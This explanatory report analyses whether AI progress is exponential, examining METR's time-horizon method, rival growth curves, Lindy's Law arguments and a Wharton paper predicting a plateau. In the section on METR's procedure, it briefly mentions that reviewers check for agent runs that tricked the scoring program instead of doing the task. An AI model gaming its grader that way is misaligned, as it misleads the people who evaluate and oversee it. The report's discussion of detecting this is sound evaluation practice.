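# Is AI progress exponential? Coding gains, better tools and the shape of the curve

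## What is being measured, and what the rival curves look like

Claims that AI is improving exponentially rest largely on tests of computer programming, where software can check most answers automatically. The best-known results come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them. METR measures a system's ability by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system gets right about half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, scored about twelve, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this made forecasts from January look far too cautious by March. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to much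 longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving on tasks that software can score. They did worse on tasks that called for judgment, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Users describe a flatter curve. Many programmers and firms report that AI sped up their work when they first adopted it, but that later, stronger models have added less than one would expect from the test results. The writer Benjamin Todd points out that expert-level scores have not brought widespread automation of office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated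 task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Forecasters disagree about how to interpret this mismatch. Some think capability is doubling at a steady pace and everyday use will catch up. Others think the doubling is slowing down, or that it is speeding up. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, but some arises because people use "exponential" and "progress" to mean different things.

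In this report, a model is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and code that produces text or code in reply to a request. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can, for instance, run the code it has just written and read the error message. An agent is a model that uses a scaffold to take many steps towards a goal. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models or agents.

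### Three kinds of growth

In everyday speech "exponential" means fast. In mathematics it means growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, whatever the percentage: savings at 1% a year grow exponentially and take about 70 years to double. With a starting value x₀ and a doubling time d, the formula is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, this is a straight line.

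A sigmoid, or logistic curve, has the same engine and a ceiling K:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

While x is much smaller than K, the curve is almost exactly the exponential above. Growth per unit of time peaks at the inflection point, when x reaches half of K. After that, each period adds less than the one before.

Under faster-than-exponential growth the doubling time itself shortens, so the line bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. A mild version puts a squared term in the exponent, as in x₀ · 2^(at + bt²) with a and b positive, and stays finite at every date. The hyperbolic version does not:

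x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/T)

A quantity that follows the hyperbola 1/(T − t) from time 0 has doubled by T/2, quadrupled by 3T/4 and grown eightfold by 7T/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity at T. No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbola can describe only a stretch of history that ends before T.

Early on, an exponential and a sigmoid are very hard to tell apart. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period when nothing limits it, then after n periods the exponential is 2^n and the sigmoid is K·2^n / (K + 2^n − 1), where K is the sigmoid's ceiling. The table shows the exponential alongside sigmoids with ceilings of a thousand and a million.

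| Periods | Exponential | Sigmoid, ceiling 1,000 | Sigmoid, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |

After five doublings, the sigmoid with the lower ceiling is 3% below the exponential, and after eight it is about 20% below. Measurements of AI are much less precise than that. In a March note on its own modelling, METR (2026) put the uncertainty from the choice of tasks alone at often a factor of two in both directions. A single reading with that margin could not separate the two curves until about period 10, when the sigmoid has already passed its inflection point. A series of readings is more informative, because an error that shifts every model's score in the same direction doesn't change the slope. Even so, a reader who looked at the table at period 8 and allowed for modest noise could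 not tell a ceiling of a million from no ceiling.

METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own series. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports no sign of slowing and adds that, when only the left-hand side of a logistic curve is being fitted, small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. The lack of slowing is evidence against a nearby ceiling but doesn't rule out a distant one. It is no easier to tell exponential growth from faster-than-exponential growth. A Bayesian reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curve shapes to METR's data, including one that saturates, and found that all four matched the past equally well but gave different forecasts. For the date at which models could handle tasks of 125 years of human work, steady exponential growth gave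 a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033, while a curve with a squared term gave July 2028 to March 2032.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's chart plots the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a statistical fit predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate (50% unless another is given). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, partly because ordinary benchmarks lack a common scale for comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025.

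The work starts with a collection of tasks, originally 170. The shortest are single steps that take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a program for testing trading strategies to make it thirty times faster. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the tasks took people eight hours or less and that measuring stronger models required longer ones, so it enlarged the collection to 228.

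METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For some tasks METR has no usable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29%. The fit treats all these times as exact, although they are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in the human times throughout the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply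 or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold and runs it on each task, about eight times in the original study and six in its current procedure. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. When a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

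The passes and fails go into a logistic regression, separately for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the two numbers to find. A computer finds the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks with many near-copies in the collection. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

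The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The same fit gives an 80% horizon of h · (1/4)^(1/β), which is 30 minutes in this example. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the choice of success rate matters a good deal to anyone relying on the result.

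The fit summarises a model's whole record in two numbers, so better results can lower the estimated 50% horizon. METR tried changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strict improvement on its real results. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The 50% horizon fell because the occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

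The logistic curve in this calculation describes how one model's success declines as tasks get longer. It is unrelated to the sigmoid in the debate about progress. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the fit doesn't use release dates. METR uses them only afterwards, when it plots each model's h on a logarithmic axis against its release date. The roughly straight line on the chart is therefore a finding about the models and doesn't come from an assumption of steady growth.

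It is harder to say what the trend line measures. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and compared that with the time humans needed. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that calling capability itself exponential would require a scale on which each added unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and that no such scale exists. Time horizons on these tasks have still grown exponentially, but it does not follow that intelligence or usefulness has done the same.

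### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Confusing the two durations is the first misreading listed in a note that METR (2026) published in January. A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes but completed several tasks of more than four hours, so it is inaccurate to describe the horizon as the longest task a model can do, roughly as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the data, does at the start. Results also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

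The horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do. As The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) observed, METR's chart does not count the jobs that AI could displace, and its tasks come only from programming and AI research. The people METR times are new to each task and lack an employee's background. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes an outsider eight hours could take an insider about half an hour to an hour and a half. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months depend on collaboration, as METR (2026) acknowledges.

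### Capability, tools and output

Arguments about AI progress often conflate what models can do, what tools let people get out of them, and what people produce. Capability is a model's success on given tasks under given conditions. Tools are the scaffolds and products through which people use the model, and a better tool can improve results even when the model stays the same. METR's chart does not completely separate capability from tools. Its staff choose and adjust a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, so the horizon measures the model and scaffold together.

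Output, the finished work of a programmer or a firm, can level off while capability keeps doubling. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a programmer's week, and meetings, reviews and decisions about what to build take the other 60%. A tool that doubles coding speed lets the programmer finish the same work in 80% of the time, a speedup of 1.25 times. A tool that makes coding ten times faster raises the speedup to 1.56, and even instant coding would raise it only to 1.67 unless AI also shortened the rest of the week. The programmer would accurately report large early gains followed by small ones, whether or not the models' capability was still growing exponentially.

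Researchers therefore have to measure output directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly assigned them to use Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer model from the same company. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup from the change of model. The pilot covered only one optimisation task with a clear numerical target, a kind of work on which Opus 4.6 had already scored unusually well, and it did not measure the speedup over working without AI.

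## The case for steady exponential growth

The case for steady growth rests on METR's record of time horizons. Since 2019, AI companies have changed their models' size, training methods and scaffolds, yet horizons have kept rising along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. People who expect the trend to continue accept that it must flatten eventually. They argue that the measurements show no flattening so far, and that forecasters who announce the end of such a trend often do so too early.

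### From two seconds to two hours

Kwa and colleagues published the original study in March 2025 and later extended it to o3, which OpenAI released that April. Across 170 tasks and 12 leading models, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, announced in February 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. A doubling time of d months multiplies horizons by 2^(12/d) each year, which is about 3.3 for seven months.

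On its results page, METR reports that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. GPT-4 shows why, since OpenAI released it in March 2023, about two-thirds of the time between GPT-2 and o3. A straight line between those two models would put GPT-4's horizon at about 73 minutes. A hyperbola would put it at 6 seconds, because nearly all of its growth falls in the final weeks. An exponential would put it at 7 minutes, close to the 5 or so that METR measured on its original tasks. METR fitted its curves to all the models, not just two, but the straight line and the hyperbola fail for the same reasons. The comparison is now dated because it leaves out most of the models that have made the trend look faster.

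Kwa and colleagues tested whether their result depended on their choices of method. Horizons at an 80% success rate doubled every 204 days, almost the same pace. When they dropped tasks that take people less than a minute and used only models from 2023 on, the trend still agreed with the earlier record, although it rose about 20% faster. They also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. The doubling time there was only about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the SWE-bench time estimates are too low for the easiest tasks, which would make weaker models look worse than they are and steepen the trend.

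If the trend is exponential, overstating every horizon by the same factor has a limited effect on forecasts. If every horizon were ten times too long, a forecast would slip by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months each. An error that grows with task length would matter more, because it could make the doubling time wrong. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if METR's longer tasks went to more skilled people, and asks METR for the data to test it.

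Task length might grow exponentially if models' error rates fall by a constant percentage each year. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and a model has the same small chance ε of ruining each one. The model then finishes half of all chains that are about 0.69/ε steps long, so halving ε doubles the length it can manage half the time. Real agents can also notice a mistake and recover, and they have become better at this. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in 2.

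### The revisions of 2026

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original tasks with a larger collection of 228. This raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as with the old tasks, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Growth looked faster over more recent periods. The doubling time was 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 on the old tasks, and 89 days since 2024, compared with 109.

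Much of that change came from the new set of tasks. On it, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, so the trend from the older models to the newer ones became steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones and therefore give a slightly different trend.

By May this collection was also too easy for the strongest models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The table converts each estimate into growth per year.

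| METR's estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, 170 tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026, harder tasks | Current pace | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

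Over three years, horizons grow about 35-fold at a rate of 3.3 times a year and a thousandfold at 10 times a year. Kwa and colleagues originally expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from 27 hours takes about 2.6 doublings. That would happen around September 2027 at the November pace and around June 2028, the early edge of their range, at the old seven-month pace.

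### Whether this is still one exponential

A trend that went from doubling every seven months to doubling every three or four is not a single exponential. Someone who defends the steady view can either attribute the apparent speed-up to noise and changes in the tasks, or accept that the pace changed once, around 2024, and argue that growth has been steady both before and since.

In 2025, noise was a reasonable explanation for the apparent acceleration. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much heavier spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks, might raise horizons to eight hours by then. GPT-5 reached a little over two, and Greenblatt saw no very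 large jumps. Five months later, METR's figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days, shorter than Greenblatt's estimate for either year. New models and new tasks had both changed the figure. Doubling times for such short periods are unstable, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it was based on seven models.

The later data are harder to reconcile with steady growth. With the old tasks, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which included the long-run figure of 196. With the new tasks it is 107 to 161 days, which excludes that figure. The speed-up also continued past the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Models crossed that stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which would have made growth look fast for a while. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was already at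 60 minutes on the January tasks, and Opus 4.5 was at 320 nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

A single change of pace fits this record better than one unbroken exponential or a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The doubling time estimated in November, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is longer than the 89 days estimated in January for the period since 2024. The two estimates use different tasks, so the difference doesn't prove a slowdown, but it doesn't support the idea that the doubling time is still falling.

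Other measures also support this view. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), argued that the best score on this index rose at a roughly constant rate until mid-to-late 2024 and at about twice that rate afterwards. The change coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. nostalgebraist also found that the rate of improvement roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic's recent acceleration came from the same improvement in training, adopted later, and the industry as a whole has sped up only once. The Anthropic data are sparse, as nostalgebraist acknowledges. Points on the ECI also have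 no natural unit, so a straight line means a gain of the same number of points each year, not necessarily the same percentage.

A puzzle from late 2026 is why faster gains in how well models predict code have not visibly sped up the growth in their capability. OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict the company's own code before any further training. METR calculates that their prediction error has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers see no matching break in the ECI or in an index of METR's own. They suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so benchmark scores can improve for reasons unrelated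 to prediction error. Techkoll also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the reverse case, in which large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a great deal but barely changed prediction error. METR's explanation is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, the smooth trend in capability is the sum of several uneven sources of improvement, and a sudden gain in one need not change the trend.

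The steady view is still tenable in this form, but it supports weaker predictions, because a growth rate that changed once can change again, in either direction. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing. A company can multiply a small part of its budget much faster than the whole, but once that part becomes large, the size of the whole budget limits its growth.

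### Why METR does not fit a ceiling

METR's reason for leaving out a sigmoid, as explained earlier, is that nobody can estimate a ceiling from data that show no slowdown. The mathematics of the curve gives a sense of how little the data can exclude. If x is the current horizon and K the ceiling, a sigmoid grows at

(rate without a ceiling) × (1 − x/K)

so growth has slowed by exactly the fraction x/K. When the horizon is 1% of the ceiling, growth is 1% slower than it would otherwise be, which no one could detect.

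Suppose METR's measurements were good enough to reveal a 20% drop in the growth rate, roughly the margin of error on the original doubling time. If they showed no drop, x/K would be below 0.2, so the ceiling would be more than five times the present horizon. With a horizon of 27 hours, that would rule out only ceilings below 135 hours, which is less than one working month. Any higher ceiling would still be possible, and so would having no ceiling within reach. Even 135 hours overstates what the measurements could rule out, because a measured doubling time averages over earlier months, when horizons were shorter and any slowdown would have been smaller.

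METR's exponential fit is therefore a sound way to describe the data, but it is only modest evidence that the trend will continue for long. Fitting a sigmoid instead, as a team at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School did in early 2026, does not solve this problem. Predicting how long the trend will last requires some basis other than the shape of the curve.

### Alexander's argument from duration

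The blogger Scott Alexander proposed such a basis in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but objects when people treat this as a reason to expect growth to slow right now. For years, UN demographers predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected additions of solar power to stall, but the additions kept growing. Alexander's third example is the Wharton team's forecast, which the next model released exceeded.

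Alexander writes that the best remedy is to understand what drives the trend. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can predict when an epidemic will slow. A forecaster without that kind of knowledge should use Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. If that time is ten minutes, a visitor can reasonably expect another eruption soon, but if it is 100,000 years, an eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence.

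Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives seven years of growth and, on this rule, about seven more. Alexander puts the chance of an end within two years at 22%. The number follows from one assumption, that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted a years, it will last at least s more only if the observer has arrived in the first a/(a + s) of its total life. The chance of that is

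P(at least s more years) = a / (a + s)

With a = 7 and s = 2, the formula gives 7/9, or 78%, so the chance of the trend ending within two years is 22%. The formula equals one half when s = a, so the median forecast is seven years.

Alexander says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median under the formula. The formula describes a Pareto distribution in which very long durations are common enough to make the mean infinite. A Pareto distribution with a mean remaining life of seven years has a thinner tail, so the chance of the trend surviving two more years falls to (7/9)² and the chance of it ending within two years rises to 40%. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution and admits to not knowing what it would mean for AI.

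The start date makes a larger difference. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative, for GPT-1, although OpenAI released that model in 2018. One could also start from 2010, when the computing power used to train AI systems began to grow faster. As Alexander states the rule, it counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If the pace changed in 2024, the current trend was only about two years old when Alexander wrote.

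| Clock starts in | Years elapsed by 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% |

The best evidence that growth is now faster than the original seven-month trend is therefore also a reason to be less confident that the faster growth will last. The 50% in the last row is the probability of any change of shape, including a further speed-up, not just of growth levelling off.

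The trend's age can also be measured in doublings instead of years. Going from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 27 hours took 15.6 doublings, and at 3.6 months each, the next two years would bring another 6.7. Applying the same formula to doublings gives a 30% chance that the trend ends within two years, compared with about 21% when counting in years from February 2019 to November 2026. Lindy's Law doesn't determine which count is right.

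Alexander's examples don't test the rule fairly, because they are all cases in which someone predicted the end of a trend too early. The airspeed record, which the post also cites, is a counterexample. It rose for about seventy years, as jets replaced propellers, but has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since the 1970s. Just as the trend ended, Lindy's Law would have predicted that it would last a median of seventy more years. One failure doesn't refute a rule that allows for early endings, but a fair test would need a sample of trends chosen without regard to how they turned out.

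It is also doubtful that forecasters know so little about AI that they need Lindy's Law. According to Alexander, they understand data centres and their costs, are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and have little idea why larger models trained on more data improve so predictably. Lindy's Law is suited to that last kind of ignorance. People can estimate limits on money, chips and electricity directly, and those estimates should override a figure that assumes no knowledge at all. Alexander allows for this in Astral Codex Ten. He reports that forecasters who model the inputs think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years, and may or may not be able to go faster after that, if AI speeds up AI research. He asks anyone who predicts an earlier stop either to show where those models go wrong or to explain why Lindy's Law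 should not be the default.

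## The case that growth is levelling off

The Wharton team that Alexander criticises did give a reason for growth to level off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that a levelling curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They say AI companies first improved models by making them larger and training them on more data, until this became too expensive. Training models to reason, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, then kept growth going. They argue that reasoning will also reach its limits, and that growth will flatten without another advance of similar size.

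Ge and colleagues argue that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile and that a plateau deserves equal consideration. They say they are not offering a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential improvement "a plausible viewpoint". Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. This claim became more prominent when the paper went to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026 and its title changed from a question to *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. However, the new abstract also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

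### A sigmoid with a four-hour ceiling

Ge and colleagues took METR's horizon estimates for 15 models that were at the frontier when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is a model's 50% horizon, d is its release date and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses to compute horizons. The ceiling is γ, while δ₁ sets how steep the curve is and δ₂ sets its position in time. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

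That date is enough to estimate the ceiling, which is twice the level at the inflection point. On 6 June 2025 the level of the best measured models was between o3's 110 minutes and the 137 minutes of GPT-5, which came out that August. That is about two hours, so the ceiling is about four hours. On this account, percentage growth had also halved by then. Ge and colleagues interpret the period since o1-preview as the nearly straight middle of the S-curve, and conclude that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear".

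They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and METR's estimates. Its square root gives a typical miss in minutes. Three of the curves in the table belong to their second model, which treats base ability and reasoning separately.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Squared error in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
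| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | Likelihood of the passes and fails | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | Likelihood of the passes and fails | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Likelihood of the passes and fails | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The sigmoid's error of 27, against 340 for the exponential, is not decisive. Both figures are in-sample, so they measure how well each curve matches the same 15 models it was fitted to. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. An exponential is a sigmoid with an infinitely high ceiling, so if both curves are fitted by the same rule, the sigmoid can always match past data at least as well. Only data from later models could show whether the bend was real.

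The comparison scored METR's curve in minutes, but METR fits logarithms, so that an error of a given factor counts equally for every model. Errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. A curve that put GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of 2 would be wrong by a factor of ten but would add only 0.1 to the sum of squared errors, while a curve that was 10% too low for GPT-5 would add 188. METR's curve was therefore bound to look worse, and a miss of 71 minutes on one recent model would be enough to produce its entire error of 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that scoring in minutes makes the comparison unfair.

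Measuring progress in minutes also affects what counts as levelling off. Time horizons curve upwards while the ECI rises in a nearly straight line, but Lewis argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Similarly, a sigmoid has an inflection point when plotted in minutes but not on a logarithmic axis, where its slope falls from the start.

The single sigmoid also fits the data more closely than their quality warrants. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a LessWrong post, METR's margin of error for GPT-4 overlaps substantially with that for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a clearly better model released 15 months later. Kwa and colleagues note that much of this error is common to all models, so it would move the curve's ceiling but not its inflection date. The rest varies between models, so a curve that typically comes within five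 minutes of such uncertain measurements is probably fitting some of the noise.

Ge and colleagues also misreport what METR did. They write that METR fitted a sigmoid, found an inflection point far in the future and used that result to rule out a plateau soon. The appendix they cite reports neither a sigmoid fit nor an inflection date. In it, Kwa and colleagues say only that a plateau is "essentially impossible to predict" without signs of levelling off, and that with only 11 frontier models, curves with more parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict well. The abstract of the ICML version of Ge and colleagues' paper repeats the mistake.

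Part of the complaint is fair, however. METR's paper plots only two alternatives to the exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola, and neither levels off. METR's projected dates for a one-month horizon are also too confident if read as a complete forecast, because they leave out any future change in the trend, which Kwa and colleagues list among their main sources of uncertainty.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

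The second model is more interesting because it proposes a cause. It splits a model's horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is base ability, which comes from a model's size, data and ordinary training, and r is the quality of its reasoning training. Each follows its own sigmoid. For a model that does not reason, the bracket equals 1. For reasoning models it rises over the years from 1 towards 1 + γ₂, so γ₂ sets the limit on how much reasoning can add. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because reasoning needs a strong base model and greatly increases what that model can do. They say this assumption is plausible but needs substantial work to validate.

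They fitted this model to METR's records of which tasks each AI passed and failed. In the fitted model, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared. The resulting curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

The two models therefore support different conclusions. The single sigmoid places the bend in the past, where the data might show it. The second model places its last bend more than six months after the release of the newest of the 15 AI models, so the estimate uses no measurements of reasoning beyond its inflection point. The date depends on extrapolating from the early part of a sigmoid, which METR considers impossible to do reliably.

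Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials in place of the two sigmoids. The error rose from 204 to 2,875, which they take as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible within their model. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the version with two exponentials could have matched the horizons much better than it did. If the gain from reasoning is set close to zero, that version becomes a single exponential, and METR's single exponential had an error of only 340. The two-exponential version scored badly partly because it was fitted to passes and fails, while the table measures errors in minutes.

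The bend in base ability could come partly from METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that gains in time horizon come more easily between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that range in March 2023, at about 4 minutes, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the top, at 29 minutes. The next tenfold gain would have been harder even if the underlying ability had kept improving at the same rate. The fitted curve for base ability bends in November 2024, just after Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the top of the range. The timing doesn't prove that the tasks caused the bend, but the fitted model can't separate that explanation from a real slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian, whose data run to May 2026, do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

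### Exponential growth as a stack of S-curves

The second model extends to any number of methods. Each method follows an S-curve, with rapid gains that slow as it approaches its limits, but overall progress can look exponential as long as new methods keep taking over. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rise in the airspeed record to three or four successive generations of engine. The record stopped rising after the ramjet because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

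Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of such a stack. They take k methods, give them all the same ceiling and steepness, space their inflection points evenly at a distance α of at least 2, and multiply them together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and f is overall capability. The theorem describes three phases.

- When x ≤ 0, before any method is near its limit, capability grows exponentially. It lies between one fifth of e^(kx) · e^(−αk(k+1)/2) and the whole of it.
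- Between jα and (j + 1)α, for each j from 0 to k − 1, capability lies between (1/20) · e^(−α(k−j+1)(k−j)/2) and e^(−α(k−j−1)(k−j)/2). Ge and colleagues summarise this phase as f(x) ≈ e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
- When x ≥ kα, after the last inflection point, capability stays between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1.

Growth slows during the middle phase, although they call it "squared exponential growth", which sounds like acceleration. The squared term in the formula is the distance remaining to the last inflection point, and the approximation implies a growth rate of k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero. Ge and colleagues likewise write that the base of the exponent becomes smaller as individual methods plateau.

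The growth rate can also be found exactly, without the theorem's bounds. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and each factor σ(x − iα) grows at the rate 1 − σ(x − iα), which is the fraction of its ceiling that it has yet to reach. The growth rate of the whole stack is therefore

Σ [1 − σ(x − iα)], summed over i from 1 to k

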